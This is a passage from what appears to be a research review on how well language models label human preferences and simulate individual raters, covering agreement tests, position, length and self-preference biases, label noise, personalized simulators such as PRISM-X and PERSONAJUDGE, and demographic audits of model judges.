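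Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labeling, in which experts compare two conversations between a user and a language model. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, yet it beat none of the three experts under the test. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was the worse judge, because when raters disagree a lot, the comparison is so noisy that it is hard to show that even a good model has an advantage.

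The test also needs the same raters to label many of the same items, but preference datasets often collect a few judgments from each of many people. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues removed that requirement in *ALTRA-TEST*. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It compares agreement among the three human labels with agreement after the replacement.

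They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For two equally common options, raters who agree 66% of the time have an alpha of about 0.32. A model passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that:

$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}})$$

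The allowance grows with human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.28, the mixed panel's may fall to about 0.21.

To check the rule, Omar and colleagues simulated raters and models with known error rates. With 200 items, 98% of models that were more accurate than the raters passed the test, as did about 1% of those that were less accurate. But when raters barely agreed, with an alpha below 0.05, a model that labeled at random passed in 62–92% of runs. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets had lower alphas, including 0.12 for choices between generated images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech.

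They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets. When models wrote out their reasoning, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each model raised this to 95. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on judging the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging how persuasive an argument was. Gemini-3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets.

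The most relevant dataset is MultiPref, which records how strongly people prefer one text response to another. Agreement among the human raters, measured by alpha, was 0.28. Replacing one rater with Gemini-3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. These differences understate the gap between the models because only one label in three changes. If a model uses each rating about as often as people do, its agreement with a typical rater differs from the human figure by 1.5 times the change in the panel's alpha. That implies an alpha of about 0.36 for Gemini and 0.22 for GPT-5.6. Models have improved a great deal since AlpacaFarm, but their agreement with individual raters remains modest because the raters disagree with each other.

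### Position, length and self-preference

The effect of a labeler's errors depends on what causes them. Suppose a labeler picks whichever response comes first in a share b of cases and otherwise judges correctly. If the order is random, the better response comes first half the time, so the labeler is wrong in half of those cases:

$$e = b \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-b)\cdot 0 = \frac{b}{2}$$

Position bias then acts as random error and multiplies every margin by (1 − b). Asking in both orders and averaging the two answers has the same effect on the margin, because a choice that depends only on position becomes a soft label of 0.5.

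Lee and colleagues' largest labeler chose the same position in both orders 18% of the time, which by this formula gives a flip rate of 9%. Their smallest did so 56% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 28%. This difference may explain much of the gap in quality between them. If labels were no better than chance on the pairs where a labeler chose the same position twice, the overall agreement figures imply that the two labelers matched human raters on about 84% and 79% of the remaining pairs, a gap of five points compared with 15 overall.

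Randomizing the order of responses keeps position bias from favoring either response, but the bias may still affect some people more than others. A labeler that relies on position more often when the choice is difficult will have a higher flip rate for people whose preferences are harder for it to predict. Simulators of individual people can also favor a position, which the next section covers.

Length bias differs from position bias because a response keeps its length wherever it appears. Suppose people prefer the longer of two responses half the time, and a labeler picks the longer one regardless of quality in 10% of cases. Its labels will favor the longer response 55% of the time, whichever response comes first. A DPO policy that fits those labels exactly, with β = 0.1 and a neutral reference policy, would produce the longer response 88% of the time, compared with 50% for the same amount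 of position bias.

In AlpacaFarm, the crowdworkers chose the longer response 62% of the time and the AI labelers 64%. For responses containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%, so the two groups had roughly the same stylistic preferences. Training on either kind of label made responses longer. The starting model's responses averaged 278 characters, and after 80 steps of reinforcement learning the average was 624 with human labels and 863 with AI labels. The extra length with AI labels may not come from the labels themselves, because Dubois and colleagues used a penalty one tenth as strong to keep that policy near its starting point.

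A preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake, because they may contain more useful information. Lee and colleagues found that both their policies wrote longer responses than the starting model but still beat it after a correction for length. But a labeler that favors length, even if only as much as the average rater does, will make more errors for someone who wants short answers than for others.

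Self-preference, a labeler's tendency to favor its own outputs, is harder to measure. A model might prefer its own answers because they are better, so researchers need human verdicts on the same answers. AlpacaFarm allows a rough comparison. Its AI labelers, most of them running on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, preferred GPT-4's responses to Davinci003's 79% of the time, compared with 70% for people. For ChatGPT's responses, the figures were 61% and 53%. These gaps are consistent with self-preference but don't establish it. The labelers also differed from people on other models, rating Davinci001, an older OpenAI model, eight points lower than people did and Meta's LLaMA five points higher.

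Randomizing the order of responses doesn't remove self-preference, just as it doesn't remove length bias. Self-preference matters most when a dataset mixes responses from several models. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT label sets of nine responses, some of which came from ChatGPT itself, so any self-preference would have pushed their policy toward ChatGPT's style. If every response comes from the labeler's own model, a general bias toward that model's writing raises all the scores equally and cancels out. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model scored responses from 1 to 10 to train a copy of itself, and evaluators preferred the trained copy's responses to the original's 66% of the time.

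### How reliable the human labels are

All these comparisons treat human labels as the standard, but people don't always rate consistently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same material twice. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs, although the prompts in some PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning as well as wording.

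In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, another person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded but equivalent request 0. Ghafouri and colleagues connect these cases with decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Their second answer may then differ because a different consideration seemed important, even if they paid attention both times.

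In PluriHarms, people who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters raters for quality may therefore also be choosing a stricter standard of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Their data are also ratings on a scale, and people may be more consistent when choosing between two visible responses.

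Noise in the human labels limits the score even a perfect labeler can reach. Suppose two raters agree 66% of the time. If everyone has the same underlying preference, so all disagreement is noise, each rater must be wrong about 22% of the time, because 0.78² + 0.22² is about 0.66. A labeler that always gave the true preference would match a given rater about 78% of the time.

Now suppose instead that raters never make mistakes and 22% of them truly want the other response. Two random raters again agree 66% of the time, and a labeler that always gives the majority's answer again matches 78% of labels. This labeler is right for everyone in the noisy crowd, but in the divided crowd it is wrong for the same 22% of people every time. Researchers can't distinguish the two situations from agreement between different raters, so they need repeated judgments from the same person.

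### How a high pooled score can hide a minority

A labeler can score well on a replacement test while ignoring minority opinions. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when raters choose between categories, a model that always outputs their majority vote gets a perfect score on the paper's measure for comparing labelers. They suggest a modified procedure for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

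Suppose 85% of raters belong to one group and 15% to another. Everyone agrees on 70% of the prompts, and on the other 30% the two groups want opposite responses. A labeler that always gives the larger group's answer matches the majority vote of three randomly chosen raters 98% of the time, while a fourth random rater matches it 94% of the time. The labeler seems better than a human by this measure, but its flip rate is zero for the larger group and 30% for the smaller one, because it is wrong for the smaller group on every prompt where the groups disagree. A labeler that always gave the smaller group's answer would match the majority vote 72% of the time.

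Omar and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated two groups of raters. Models that followed the larger group usually passed their test, even if they were somewhat noisier than the raters, but models that followed a much smaller group rarely passed, even if they were more accurate about that group's preferences than its own members were.

They also ran the test separately within 13 overlapping demographic groups in DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters, who agreed with each other more than any other group. The failures were narrow, and running 13 tests makes a chance failure more likely, but the pooled result did not show them.

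## Simulated judgments compared with the same person's own

To test whether a simulator is right about a particular person, researchers need the simulator's judgment and that person's own judgment of the same material. Agreement with a pool of raters isn't enough, because a simulator can match the pool overall and still be wrong about individuals in it. Several studies have collected paired judgments, which allow a direct estimate of the flip rate.

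### Thin profiles and dropped labels

In an early test, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) gave GPT-4 a person's profile, a question and two responses, and asked which response that person would prefer. GPT-4 matched 72.8% of participants' choices on PRISM, 63.5% on OpinionQA (Americans' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions) and 59.1% on a dataset of reactions to upsetting news articles. Guessing would match 50%. GPT-4 reached 94.6% on a set of Reddit posts, but there one of the two options openly reflected a detail in the profile, so the task was closer to reading comprehension.

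Dong and colleagues attribute much of the error to profiles that contain too little relevant information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, barely helps predict which drinks they like. A comparison with human guessers supports this explanation. On 300 OpinionQA questions, the majority vote of three crowdworkers who saw the same profiles was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. If people can't do much better with the same information, a stronger model may not help much.

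When Dong and colleagues cut the PRISM profiles down to the person's religion, GPT-4's overall accuracy stayed at about 73%. They point out that many PRISM pairs contain one response that is clearly better, whoever is judging. So although GPT-4 had a profile, it mostly acted as an ordinary AI labeler on this dataset. On OpinionQA, where no answer is better than another in general, the same cut lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%.

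The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and used 80 as the threshold for counting a label as certain.

| Dataset | Certain labels | Accuracy when certain | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 120 of 991 | about 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 | about 80% | 60% |
| News reactions | 4 of 506 | too few to judge | 59% |

A developer who kept only the labels the simulator was certain about would have much more accurate data, but would discard 88% of the PRISM labels and 84% of the OpinionQA labels. The discarded labels are unlikely to be a random sample. With only religion in the profile, GPT-4 was still certain about 92 PRISM pairs and labelled 88% of them correctly. That profile contains too little about the person to explain the certainty, so these are probably pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. If so, the filter removes many of the comparisons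 on which people differ, which are the reason for using a simulator.

Filtering out uncertain labels can remove more of some people's labels than others'. Suppose a simulator has a flip rate of 20% for group A and 30% for group B, and the groups are the same size. If the errors are random, a label's weight is one minus twice the flip rate, which is 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Suppose the filter then keeps 40% of group A's labels, with a flip rate of 5%, and 10% of group B's, with a flip rate of 15%. The remaining labels are more accurate for both groups, but group A's influence is now 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and group B's is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to about 5. Giving the groups equal total weight again would correct most of this imbalance, but it wouldn't restore the dropped comparisons on which group B disagreed with everyone else. Dong and colleagues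 count the comparisons they kept, not the people those comparisons came from, so their results don't show how often this happens.

### The same experiment with people and with simulators

The largest study of this kind is PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues invited back people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, tried four models. Each participant completed four rounds. In one they could talk about anything, and in the others they discussed their values, a controversial topic or their emotional wellbeing. In every round they talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which, then ranked the conversations and rated each from 0 to 100.

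One of the four models was a standard eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Kirk and colleagues had trained two others from it on the PRISM ratings, the shared policy and the conditioned policy. The fourth was a Llama model that had not been trained on those ratings but was given a description of the participant in its prompt.

GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographics and self-descriptions. In the first condition, it read the four transcripts from one of the person's rounds and ranked them. In the second, it received only the instructions about the topic, held its own conversations with the four models, and ranked those. The profiles were two years old, but 92% of participants agreed that their description of how an AI should behave still applied, so outdated profiles probably explain little of the error.

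To compare two rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. Suppose a participant ranks them P, Q, R, S from best to worst and the simulator ranks them Q, P, S, R. The two rankings disagree about P and Q and about R and S, but agree about the other four pairs. With C for the number of pairs in agreement and D for the number in disagreement, tau is:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6} = \frac{4-2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

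Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and 0 on average for random ones. The share of pairs on which two rankings disagree is (1 − τ)/2. If we treat each pair as a preference label, this share is the flip rate e, so τ = 1 − 2e. Random errors multiply a group's margin by this same factor.

As a benchmark, the researchers turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person gave in the same round. The comparison with simulators covers 1,855 rounds from 497 people.

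| | Simulator reads the person's transcripts | Simulator holds its own conversations | Person's ratings against own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the models' overall standing | 0.99 | 0.98 | |
| Average tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Implied flip rate | 39% | 44.5% | 21.5% |
| Favorite model identified | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

Some of the simulator's disagreement with individuals in the second condition may be legitimate, because it judged different conversations from the ones the person had. In the first condition, it judged the same material as the person and still reversed their preference in about two pairs in five.

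Random guessing would identify the favorite 25% of the time, but this is a lenient baseline because some models were more popular than others. Compared with the standard Llama model, the odds of being ranked first were 1.7 times as high for the conditioned policy, 1.6 times as high for the shared policy and 0.8 times as high for the model with a description in its prompt. Taken at face value, these ratios imply that the conditioned policy was the favorite in about a third of rounds. Always guessing the conditioned policy, without knowing anything about the participant, would therefore have been about as accurate as the simulator that held its own conversations. The simulator that read the transcripts was about seven percentage points more accurate than this fixed guess.

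Some of the error for individuals comes from the order in which the transcripts were presented. GPT-4o ranked the first transcript best in 33.8% of rounds and the last in 15.0%. When it had held the conversations itself, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. People's choices were close to even across positions, though they chose the last transcript slightly more often than the others, at 28.6%. Randomizing the order kept this bias from favoring any model overall, but the bias still produced wrong labels for individuals, because each simulator was given each set of conversations in only one order.

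### How individual errors cancel in the aggregate

Overall results can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. Equal random errors preserve the order of two models, as the theory showed, and errors that cancel out also preserve the exact split. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 prefer model X and 40 prefer model Y. A simulator that has no information about individuals labels 60 of them "X" at random and the rest "Y". On average, it correctly labels 36 of the people who prefer X and 16 of those who prefer Y, so 52% of its labels are correct, although its overall result of 60 to 40 matches the true split.

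Offsetting errors of this kind probably matter in PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's strength with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings. The strengths from the simulated rankings were close to the human ones in size as well as order, typically differing by about 0.01, whereas purely random errors would have pulled the four strengths toward each other. People and simulators also tended to favor, to a similar degree, conversations in which the model wrote more, was more specific and flattered the user. A simulator with the tastes of an average participant can get the aggregate results right while missing how any particular participant differs from the average.

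The correlation of 0.99 is also based on only four models, some of which were clearly better than others. The simulator that read the transcripts ranked the shared policy above the conditioned one, whereas people preferred the conditioned one by about 1.5 rating points out of 100. This comparison matters most for judging whether personalization works.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as randomly chosen people from 12 countries, and compared their answers with real survey results. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and averaging over more models of the same kind would not remove that part. About two thirds of the shared error was constant across countries, so it canceled when one country's result was subtracted from another's but remained in the estimate for each country. Even for differences between countries, the average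 error was 17 percentage points, compared with 20 for single countries. These are survey percentages rather than preference labels, but the same logic applies to a developer who hopes to cancel errors by combining several simulators.

### What simulated people talk about

If simulators write the prompts as well as the labels, the training data will cover different topics from those real people would raise. In PRISM-X, the simulated participants tended to discuss familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only the real participants brought up abortion, British immigration, the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and events after GPT-4o's training cutoff. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's training data and to safety training that discourages it from raising sensitive subjects. A model trained on such conversations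 would get few labels on the topics that divide people most.

The simulated participants also resembled each other more than real people did. The researchers turned each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between every pair of participants in the same round. The distances between simulated participants were so much smaller than those between real people that the two distributions barely overlapped. The difference was largest for conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most while the simulated participants remained tightly clustered.

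An automated grader scored the real messages 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness and the simulated ones 2.3. Simulated participants flattered the models, disclosed more about themselves and repeated phrases from their profiles. The models gave them more specific and more opinionated answers than they gave real people. In human conversations, a flattering message from the user tended to make the model's next reply more flattering, but in simulated ones it made the next reply slightly less so.

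*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used a model to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and gave more positive feedback than the real users did. The pattern therefore persists in newer and more varied models.

### Learning from a person's past judgments

A list of someone's past judgments may say more about their taste than demographics or a self-description. In PERSONAJUDGE, He and colleagues tested this with 32 professional annotators, who compared pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset. The annotators chose the more helpful response in one task and the more harmless one in the other, and could answer "neutral" in both. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgments. Afterwards,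 the annotators watched a replay of their work and explained their reasoning aloud.

The researchers kept 60 of each annotator's judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. The simulators were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier. Each received one, two, four or eight examples from one annotator. It then predicted whether that annotator would have a preference and, if so, which response they would prefer. The table gives accuracy averaged across the four models and, where they saw examples, across the four numbers of examples.

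| What the model saw | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Random guessing among three options would give 33.3% accuracy. Reasons improved the predictions most, but giving them took an annotator about five minutes per pair, while the judgment itself took less than one. Records of clicks, scrolling and pauses took no extra annotator time to collect, but made the predictions worse.

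The configuration that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which is 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points higher than the same model without examples. These gains probably overstate what a developer should expect, because this configuration was one of the best of 64. After a correction for testing all 64, only three gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness were statistically significant.

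To check whether examples helped only by showing the model what the task looks like, the researchers gave the simulators another annotator's examples instead. On harmlessness, accuracy was 47.7% with the person's own examples and 45.0% with another annotator's. On helpfulness, it was 51.5% and 47.1%. The advantage of using the person's own examples was larger with four or eight examples than with one. The simulators therefore did learn something about individuals, but this raised accuracy by only a few percentage points.

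The low scores partly reflect the third option. When both the annotator and the simulator chose a side, they chose opposite sides about 28% of the time on harmlessness and 30% on helpfulness, calculated from He and colleagues' breakdown of the errors. These flip rates are lower than in PRISM-X and similar to GPT-4's on PRISM in 2024, although the datasets differ too much for an exact comparison.

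Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *DRACULA*, reached a similar conclusion about profiles on a different task. Over five weeks, 19 computer scientists used a system that writes research reports and chose which of its suggestions, such as adding a section on datasets, the system should follow. GPT-5 then predicted their choices. The researchers scored the predictions with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected suggestions, so always predicting the more common answer scores poorly. Random guessing scored 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.61 when given a thousand examples drawn from all the users, and 0.68 when given a user's own full history of around 300 choices. It scored only 0.60 with five rules that the users wrote about their ideal system, and 0.63 with five rules that it inferred from their choices.

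In this study, adding the users' reasons to their history made almost no difference. Reasons may matter most when a simulator has only a few judgments to learn from, as in PERSONAJUDGE.

### Who is hard to simulate

In PERSONAJUDGE, accuracy averaged over all configurations ranged across annotators from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. He et al. found two traits that predicted low accuracy.

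Simulators tended to be less accurate for annotators who often chose "neutral". The correlation between an annotator's share of neutral judgments and the simulators' accuracy was −0.89 on helpfulness, but only −0.27 on harmlessness. People chose neutral in 31% of helpfulness judgments and 44% of harmlessness judgments, while the models without examples did so in at most 4%. With examples, the models chose neutral more often, but recognized only 24% of people's neutral judgments on helpfulness and 36% on harmlessness.

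The models' default choices matched one annotator's harmlessness judgments at most 18% of the time, far below chance, as one would expect for someone who nearly always chose neutral. Average accuracy for this person rose to 78% with four examples, then fell to 61% with eight.

Most preference datasets have no neutral option, so a simulator that rarely predicts indifference would assign false preferences to people who are often indifferent, at least if the developer stores hard labels. This would keep happening to the same people. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one also tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). How easy a person was to simulate was much less consistent between tasks (correlation 0.18). Ten people are too few to be confident in either correlation.

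The other trait is how often an annotator disagreed with the majority of the others who judged the same pair. Simulators were less accurate for annotators who disagreed more often, with correlations between disagreement and accuracy of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. The relationship holds after accounting for neutral judgments, though less firmly on helpfulness. This is a problem for anyone who wants simulators to represent minority tastes, because flip rates are highest for people with unusual preferences. The next section covers whether such people are concentrated in particular demographic groups.

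He and colleagues also looked only at judgments where an annotator disagreed with the majority label for that pair, which were 20% of harmlessness judgments and 23% of helpfulness judgments. A predictor that always gave the majority label would score zero on these. The simulators matched the annotator's answer 36.7% and 36.0% of the time, respectively, and the researchers treat this as evidence that the simulators capture individual differences. The evidence is weak, because random guessing among three options would score 33.3%. The simulators also disagreed with the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the annotator did. This may partly be because a pair that divides human annotators is likely to be hard for a model too, so the swap of examples between annotators is a cleaner test of individual differences.

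Always predicting the answer that an annotator gives most often was about as accurate as using the average simulator. The simulators scored 1.9 percentage points below this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. This result matters less for training a policy, because the rule would produce useless preference labels. He and colleagues randomized the order of the responses, so an annotator's habit of picking the first one, or neutral, doesn't indicate which response is better. The rule is accurate mainly because it predicts indifference.

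### Training a simulator on one person

The simulators described so far received information about a person only through the prompt. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, instead changed the model's weights. They used two datasets, each labeled throughout by the same four annotators. In one, annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, they scored how closely two texts match in meaning, from −5 to 5. The annotators explained every decision in writing.

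For each annotator, the researchers trained a separate set of additional weights on hundreds of that person's labels and explanations. They then trained these weights further with a variant of DPO. The winning response was the target annotator's label and explanation, and the losing response was another annotator's for the same item, treated as worse only because it came from someone else. In the first dataset, the researchers used only pairs in which both annotators had given the same label, so this stage taught the model how a person explains a decision rather than which decision they make.

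On the first dataset, trained models matched annotators' labels more often than prompted ones. The best prompt for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, contained 50 of the annotator's examples and a written summary of their habits. With it, the model matched 54.5% of the annotator's labels, compared with 63.8% after ordinary training and 62.7% after the DPO stage. For an even smaller Llama model, the figures were 41.2%, 51.2% and 51.2%. The DPO stage made the explanations easier to recognize as a particular person's, but it didn't make the labels more accurate.

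Chen and colleagues also tested whether annotators could be identified from their judgments. After removing as much of the item's influence as they could, they trained a classifier to tell which of the four people had produced a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time for a single judgment and 96% of the time for the average of 50. This suggests that individual differences are real and stable but small compared with the effect of the item, so a simulator can learn only a little about a person from each label.

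The approach has drawbacks that limit its use for preference labels. A new person has no history to train on, and each additional person needs a separate set of weights. When the researchers used one set of weights for all four annotators and told the model whom to imitate, its output reflected the differences between them much less clearly. Prompting also worked better with much larger models, which narrowed the gap in label accuracy between the two methods. The tasks were about language and logic, so they don't show how much the method would help predict a person's preferences among chat responses.

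### Human self-consistency as a ceiling

Noise in a person's own labels limits the score of even a perfect simulator. Researchers often treat self-consistency as that limit, but the true maximum can be higher, as in the previous section's example of raters who agree 66% of the time. Let S be the probability that two of a person's judgments agree, and M the accuracy of a simulator that always gives the person's settled preference. If the person's mistakes are independent, then:

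$$2M - 1 = \sqrt{2S - 1}$$

In PRISM-X, people's ratings and rankings had an average tau of 0.57, so S was about 78.5%. The formula then gives an M of about 88%, or a tau of 0.75. On the same assumptions, the simulator that read the transcripts would agree with people's settled preferences on about 65% of pairs, compared with 61% for their stated rankings. The simulator's shortfall is therefore larger than a comparison with 0.57 suggests.

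The assumption of independence is doubtful because participants gave their ratings and rankings in the same session, about the same conversations. A passing mood could affect both, and they could remember one while giving the other. Participants may be less consistent over longer periods. He and colleagues did not measure self-consistency, and they name this as a gap in their study.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a stronger simulator and a repeat test of people's own judgments. Its 87 participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on personal information from their chat history and recent life. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when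 it had been slight.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 saw the question, the relevant personal information and both answers, and matched 58.1% of people's strong preferences. Always choosing the answer without personal information would have matched 55.0%. Presenting the answers in both orders and combining the results hardly changed accuracy, so position bias doesn't explain the low accuracy. GPT-5.2 chose the personalized answer in 67% of comparisons, while people did so in 45%. This bias would teach a policy trained on its judgments to bring up personal details more often than people want.

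The researchers then trained a small model on the participants' choices. It weighs 12 features of a comparison, such as differences in length, the relevance of the personal information and whether an answer makes unjustified assumptions about the person. The model matched 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose choices it had not seen in training. The researchers describe this as close to the repeat rate of 73.9%, but by the formula above, a perfect predictor could reach about 85% at that repeat rate, so there may be more room for improvement. The 85% estimate is rough because the repeat rate for strong preferences comes from 46 comparisons.

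This model was also more accurate when it was more confident, reaching 83.7% on the half of comparisons where its confidence was highest and 88.8% on the top quarter. Dropping uncertain labels therefore still raises accuracy with newer methods, but, as in 2024, the remaining comparisons may come disproportionately from people with common tastes.

GPT-5.2's result shows that a recent model with rich personal information can still do little better than a constant guess. It doesn't show that simulators have stopped improving, because the researchers had selected pairs in which personal information made a large difference to the answer, which probably made the task harder than PRISM.

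*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' judgments about what someone would prefer often don't fit any single set of values, so a label can depend on how the researcher phrases the question. The paper recommends putting the same questions to people to see whether models are less consistent than the humans they replace.

Average self-consistency can also hide large differences between people. Five months after their first study, Balepur and colleagues asked 18 of the computer scientists to choose again from the suggestions for four of their earlier questions. On average, GPT-5 predicted the original choices about as well as people's new choices did, scoring 0.664 compared with 0.672. But individual self-consistency ranged from 0.43 to 0.95. GPT-5 was a better predictor than the new choices of some of the least consistent people, but a much worse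 one than those of the most consistent people.

Some people had a reason for changing their choices. One first asked for definitions because the report was for an audience, but later rejected them because they already knew the terms themselves. In such cases the person has no settled preference for the formula to recover, and a simulator would need to know the purpose of the report. Changes of mind can't explain GPT-5's errors for the people who made nearly the same choices five months later.

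## Audits by demographic group and country

Simulators make more mistakes about people with unusual preferences, who may be more common in some demographic groups and countries. Audits can test this by comparing a model's accuracy between groups, but most use people's ratings of a single text, such as how offensive a comment is, or their answers to survey questions, rather than preference labels. These audits can show whose views a model reproduces best, but they don't measure a flip rate.

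For *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) collected 29 tests in which 2,073 people picked their favorite from several designs, mainly for websites and apps. GPT-4.1 simulated each audience and identified its favorite design in 53% of 78 tasks, compared with 65% for the newer GPT-5.2. Adding details about the audience made little difference. But the researchers compared whole audiences, so their results don't show whether the simulations were worse for some groups than for others.

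### Judges with and without a demographic profile

Even when a model is given no information about the rater, its ratings may resemble one group's more than another's. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for this tendency. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets, each on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the models' ratings with about 43,000 ratings by 971 people who had stated their gender, age, race and education. They then gave each model a profile containing one or two of those attributes and asked for ratings again.

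They compared whole distributions of ratings, not just averages. Let P_k be the share of a model's probability at or below point k on the scale, and Q_k the share of a group's ratings at or below that point. The similarity score is:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|P_k - Q_k\right|$$

The sum is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and by how many points, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the two distributions are at opposite ends of the scale.

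Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment that criticized men for making laws about women's bodies. On the five-point scale, two men chose 2 and two chose 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups had the same average, but the women's ratings were more spread out. With a male profile, Llama 3.1 70B put most of its probability on 2 and 3 and scored 0.91. With a female profile, it put 84% on 1 ("not offensive at all"), missed the split among the women and scored 0.67.

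Eleven of the models came in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which had also gone through post-training. When given no profile, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian annotators. The average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving just under a fifth of the ratings by one point. Averaged over the three tasks, every model was closest to annotators with a college degree. The gap between men and women was below 0.01.

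Which annotators the models were closest to depended on the task. Nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less on offensiveness, and half were closest to Asian annotators on politeness.

The size of the gaps also depends on how many people from each group rated each text. If a group is evenly split between two neighboring points on the rating scale and a model predicts that split, the model scores 1 with many raters but 0.875 with a single rater, because one person gives only one rating. That loss is larger than either racial gap, and many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rater per group for every text, the gaps shrank. Some of the base models' gaps reversed, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White annotators better than Black annotators. The evidence is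 therefore good for the direction of the racial gap in instruction-tuned models, but not for its size.

### What a demographic profile changes

Adding a profile raised the average score of base models by 0.014 but made almost no difference to the average for instruction-tuned models, where gains for some groups offset losses for others. Giving the instruction-tuned models a Black profile lowered their score for matching Black annotators by 0.033 compared with using no profile. Scores also fell for women, Asian annotators and people with graduate degrees, while they rose slightly for men, White annotators and people with a high-school education or a college degree. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minorities, but the results for education don't fit that description neatly.

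The minority profiles reduced the match mostly on offensiveness ratings, by 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women, the largest effect in the study. None of the profiles reduced the match on politeness ratings.

The profiles appear to shift ratings in a direction largely unrelated to the group's actual ratings. The table shows this for offensiveness, with the five-point scale rescaled to 0–1.

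| Group | How far its average rating differs from everyone's | How far its profile moves instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
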